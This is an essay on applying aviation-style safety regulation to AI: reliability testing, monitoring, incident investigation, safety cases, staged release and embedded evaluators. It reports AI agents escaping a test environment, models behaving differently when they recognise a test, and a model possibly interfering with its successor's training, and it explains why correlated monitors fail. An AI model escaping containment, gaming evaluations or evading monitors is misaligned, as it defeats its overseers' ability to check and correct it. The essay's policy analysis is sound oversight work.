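Suppose a regulator held an AI system to aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The obvious test is to run the system and wait. If it fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(-λT). To show with 95% confidence that λ is below one in a billion, testers need a run so long that a worse system would have less than a 5% chance of completing it:

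T = −ln(0.05) / (1 / 1,000,000,000) ≈ 3 billion hours

That is about 340,000 years for one system, or 34 years for 10,000 copies running at once. One failure during that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

In 1993 the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli looked for a shortcut to measuring the reliability of life-critical software and found none. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they first considered extrapolating from the bugs that programmers had already fixed. In an earlier experiment, one program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to be reliable enough for flight control, and it would have to run for hundreds of thousands of years to reveal the last bug.

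Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program, which then vote on each answer. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, at least two of them will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Proving that two versions almost never fail together takes as much testing as the voting was supposed to save.

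AI developers face the same problem when they use one model to monitor another. If a model misbehaves on one task in 1,000 and its monitor misses one case in 1,000, harm gets through once in a million tasks only if the two fail independently. Models trained on similar data may have the same blind spots. In the worst case, the monitor misses every case and the rate stays at one in 1,000.

Aviation regulators therefore assess how rigorously the manufacturer developed the software, rather than asking for a test that proves the one-in-a-billion figure. Under DO-178C, the standard they accept for airliner software, engineers first work out what would happen to the aircraft if the software failed. Software whose failure could cause a crash must meet 71 objectives, and software whose failure would have only minor effects must meet 26. The engineers link every requirement to the code that carries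 it out and to the tests that check it, and they must explain any code that no requirement calls for. For the most critical software, someone other than the author checks much of this work.

Levy and Perl write that no commercial aircraft crash on record is due to a failure of software certified under this standard. That record is impressive, but it depends on what counts as a software failure. The 737 MAX's MCAS software, for example, correctly implemented a dangerous specification.

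This method is hard to apply to a language model because its behaviour is learned. No programmer wrote the instructions that make it refuse one request and obey another, so there is no code to link to a requirement. A single prompt can run nearly every line of the program that operates the model while testing almost none of the model's behaviour. Researchers can sometimes prove mathematically what a very small network will do, as they did for an aircraft collision-avoidance system with about 300 artificial neurons. Levy and Perl regard such proofs as impractical beyond a few thousand neurons, and frontier models are vastly larger.

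They prefer a statistical method called RoMA. It makes many small random changes to an input, records the network's confidence in its top wrong answer each time, and fits a bell curve to the results to estimate how often the network would give a wrong answer. On networks small enough to check exactly, the estimates were within 1% of the true figure and took under 16 minutes, compared with hours for the exact method. But the results don't always fit a bell curve. Butler and Finelli's warning also applies, because a method that estimates common failures well may still be badly wrong about very rare ones.

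Ordinary testing before release can support only modest claims about AI. A million test tasks without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about three in a million. If customers then gave the model 100 million tasks a day, it could still fail about 300 times daily. Test results may also be too favourable, because a model can behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, notes this in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), drawing on joint work with OpenAI.

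Widely used models build up experience quickly. If 10 million copies ran at once, they would complete 3 billion hours in under two weeks. But the public would be doing the testing. Aviation's limit of one catastrophe per billion hours would also be far too lax if it applied to each copy, because it would allow 10 million copies to cause about 88 catastrophes a year. A regulator would have to limit the yearly total for all the copies instead.

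Numbers remain useful for failures common enough to measure. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that software reliability can sometimes be measured, and that a company that merely follows a standard in those cases may miss chances to reduce risk. For example, an AI developer can measure how often a filter misses a known kind of attack. For the rarest disasters, regulators could copy aviation's practice of demanding more rigorous work where a failure would be worse. But aviation has decades of evidence that its development rules produce reliable software. Nobody has comparable evidence about training AI, so a developer might follow every rule and still produce a dangerous model.

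### Reporting and investigating accidents

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents. Since 1975 it has been independent of the department that contains the aviation regulator, the FAA, so it is free to criticise the FAA. It can demand records and wreckage, but it can't punish anyone or make rules. Lawyers can't use its conclusion about the cause of an accident as evidence in a suit for damages, which gives manufacturers less reason to obstruct it.

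AI has part of aviation's system for reporting and investigating accidents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. But neither creates an independent body to reconstruct what happened. The nearest equivalent is voluntary. In July 2026 METR set out the questions that an outside investigation of AI misbehaviour should answer and the access it might need. It later published a brief investigation of how OpenAI's agents behaved in the Hugging Face attack. Unlike the NTSB, which can investigate a crash without the manufacturer's permission, METR has no legal power to demand a developer's records.

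In one respect, AI incidents should be easier to investigate than plane crashes. If the developer has kept the model and its records, investigators can put the model back in the same situation a thousand times, count how often it misbehaves, then change one detail and try again. They can't do that with a crew and aircraft lost in a crash. To make this possible, a law would have to require developers to keep those records, much as airliners have to carry flight recorders.

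The strongest argument against copying aviation's openness is that an AI report can help attackers. Publishing the cause of a rudder fault helps airlines fix it, but anyone could use the exact wording that gets past a model's safeguards. Investigators could share such details with developers first and publish them later, as security researchers often do with software flaws.

Confidential reporting by staff is harder to copy. NASA can protect a pilot by removing the name from a report, because thousands of pilots fly similar routes. But if only five people saw an AI agent escape from a test, their manager can probably guess who reported it. The reports would also need investigators to follow them up, and many hospitals failed to provide any. Even so, an AI reporting system would cost little to try, and staff would probably have many incidents to report, judging by those of 2026.

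### Certification and safety cases

Before a manufacturer can sell an airliner, it agrees with the FAA on which rules apply and how it will show that the design meets each one. The FAA can add special conditions for a feature that the existing rules don't cover. It then certifies the design, and the manufacturer needs further approval for any major change.

The main attraction of certification for AI is that the developer has to provide the evidence. If nobody knows whether a model is safe, the developer must wait, whereas a regulator that can only withdraw products has to prove that the model is dangerous. But a certificate applies to a particular design, and an AI developer may update a model every few weeks. Customers also connect the model to tools and data that the developer has never seen. Approving every version would overwhelm a regulator, but if it approved only the first, that version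 might soon be out of use.

A safety case seems more suitable because it doesn't require detailed rules in advance. The developer makes a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and provides evidence for each step. The developer might argue that a model can't carry out a serious cyberattack, or that it can but safeguards would stop the attack. British regulators have relied on safety cases in the nuclear and offshore oil industries. OpenAI has begun to write safety cases for training its models, and Anthropic publishes risk reports that serve a similar purpose.

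These arguments need critical review. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that covers AI systems that automate AI research, and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

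The August report did better, but outside review still mattered. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was probably true, but it concealed how close the estimate was to two.

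Without such a reader, a safety case can become a formality. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, but the official review found that the people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for over 30 years. They had also left about 40% of the hazards they identified unresolved. An AI company that already believes its model is safe could easily write a similar document.

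### Step-by-step testing

Test pilots fly a new airliner slowly at first, compare its behaviour with the engineers' predictions, and go faster only if the two agree. Before the FAA certifies an airliner with a new type of jet engine, it requires at least 300 hours of flying in conditions like normal service. Three hundred hours without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about one per 100 hours, so the flights are useful mainly for finding faults and checking predictions.

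Regulators also extend what an aircraft may do after it enters service. Twin-engine airliners once had to stay within an hour of an airport in case an engine failed. In the 1980s the FAA began to allow flights up to two hours away, then three, for aircraft whose engines had proved reliable. Under the three-hour standard, each engine may shut down in flight no more than about once per 50,000 hours. At that rate, one of the two engines fails about once per 25,000 flight-hours, and the other has about a 6 in 100,000 chance of failing during a three-hour diversion. If the failures are independent, both engines fail about once per 400 million flight-hours. A mechanic could make the same mistake on both engines, so airlines avoid having one person do the same job on both.

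AI developers already release some models in stages. In 2019 OpenAI published the GPT-2 language model in four sizes over nine months while watching for misuse, and developers now often release a model to selected customers first. A closer equivalent of the engine rule would limit how long an AI agent may work without supervision. A regulator might allow an hour at first, then a day once the agent's rate of unauthorised actions had stayed below a published figure. This would let people use the agent while the evidence accumulated.

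An early stage may not reveal the most serious dangers. If one user in a million would try to build a weapon with a model's help, a trial with 10,000 users has a 99% chance of including no such person. A model might also misbehave only when it has more freedom. A good record for one model is weak evidence that its successor will be safe. Releasing a model's weights for download skips the later stages.

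Staged release to customers also starts too late to catch some failures. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model that a company uses internally could also interfere with the training of its successor long before release. Unlike an aircraft that is still being designed, an AI model can do damage while still in training, so the stages would have to begin with training and internal use.

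### Inspectors inside the company

If the danger begins inside the company, outside inspectors may have to work there. The FAA assigns inspectors to airlines and to Boeing's factories. The NRC keeps at least two at each American nuclear plant, and moves them after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. The law gives these inspectors access, so they don't depend on the company for it.

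In September 2026 Amodei promised evaluators employee-like access at Anthropic, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the company's arrangement to regulators' practice of placing examiners in large banks. Six people from METR received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in certain categories, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

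OpenAI announced a more limited trial in November with four organisations. Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, will review OpenAI's tests for faults such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. The table compares three of the arrangements.

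| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and period | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to the company's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, records and staff | A few models, selected tests and records |
| Limits on publication | Company can remove information in narrow categories | Company can request removal of confidential information | The same, and no results about models used only internally |

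METR will also examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work. He welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the programme as much more restrictive than promised.

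Some of OpenAI's terms are reasonable for a first attempt. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, will publish which requests the company refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof, though it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. But the ban on publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally is a serious weakness, because outsiders know least about those models.

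Even when an assessor has good access, the public may not be able to check the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had roughly doubled its rate of progress on well-specified tasks. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That worry is legitimate if the aim is to slow a race, but without that evidence readers have to trust METR.

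*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues against relying on METR, an AI evaluator, as that check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. SE Gyges points out that an accountant would normally have to withdraw from auditing people they had lived with or dated. SE Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. The roughly $71 million in funding commitments that METR raised in six months should help with staffing, but not with the social ties or Anthropic's control over access.

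Few specialists understand frontier models well enough to inspect them, and many know each other. A rule that excluded anyone with friends at an AI company might leave nobody competent to do the work. A regulator could pay the evaluators, choose which company each one inspects and move them regularly, as the NRC does. Developers would then have much less influence over the evaluators, even if the same people did the work.

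### Is aviation the wrong model?

A more general objection is that aviation became safe by learning from thousands of deaths, while AI has few past disasters to learn from and may cause one too large to survive. In 1972, more than 2,000 people died in airliner accidents, when airlines carried about a tenth as many passengers as they do now.

Aviation once lacked most of the advantages it has today. When the first jet airliner, the British Comet, entered service in 1952, its designers didn't fully understand how repeated changes in cabin pressure would weaken the metal. Two Comets broke up in flight in early 1954, killing 56 people. Investigators put another Comet in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure until the cabin split, after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. Manufacturers everywhere learned from the result. So a field can investigate accidents and share what it finds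 before it has stable designs or a long record.

The Comet's example supports investigating AI's smaller failures now, but it does not show how to prevent a first failure that is also the worst. Investigators would also struggle to tell how close a small AI failure came to being a large one. Two aircraft that pass within 100 metres of each other have clearly come close to colliding, but when an AI agent escapes from a test and does little damage, nobody knows how many more things would have had to go wrong for it to kill people.

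Nuclear power may be a better guide than aviation to handling harm that has no natural limit. Reactor designers try to prevent accidents, but they also build a strong containment structure in case prevention fails. At Three Mile Island, that structure kept nearly all the radioactive material inside even though the core had partly melted. AI developers could likewise isolate a model's computers so that a failure does limited damage, whatever its cause. Unlike radiation, however, an AI agent can search for a way out, and OpenAI's agents have already found a way out of a test environment.

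Another difference is deliberate misuse, since aviation's failure targets cover accidents but not hijackings. Aviation handles attackers separately, with measures such as passenger screening and locked cockpit doors. The two kinds of protection can conflict. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used the reinforced door to lock out his captain and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing 150 people. AI developers would also need separate measures against attackers, since methods like RoMA cover only accidental failures.

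AI models also have no single purpose. The FAA certifies an aircraft for stated conditions, while a language model may write a poem and then help to run a power station. Medicines regulators have more experience than the FAA with products whose effects nobody can fully predict from the design. They approve a drug for particular diseases after tests on tens, then hundreds, then often thousands of people, and watch for side effects afterwards. An AI regulator could require similar evidence before a hospital or power station used a model. But that would do little about the worst forms of misuse, because the people responsible would not apply for approval.

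AI designs change quickly, which is probably the best reason to look beyond aviation. Bank examiners judge whether a bank can recognise and control its risks, rather than approving every loan, and they continue to do so as its products change. An AI regulator could likewise license the developer and inspect how it trains, tests and secures its models, instead of certifying each version. This would avoid a queue of models waiting for approval, but the regulator would have to be willing to act on what its inspectors found. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 open findings against it and had not made it fix its problems in time.
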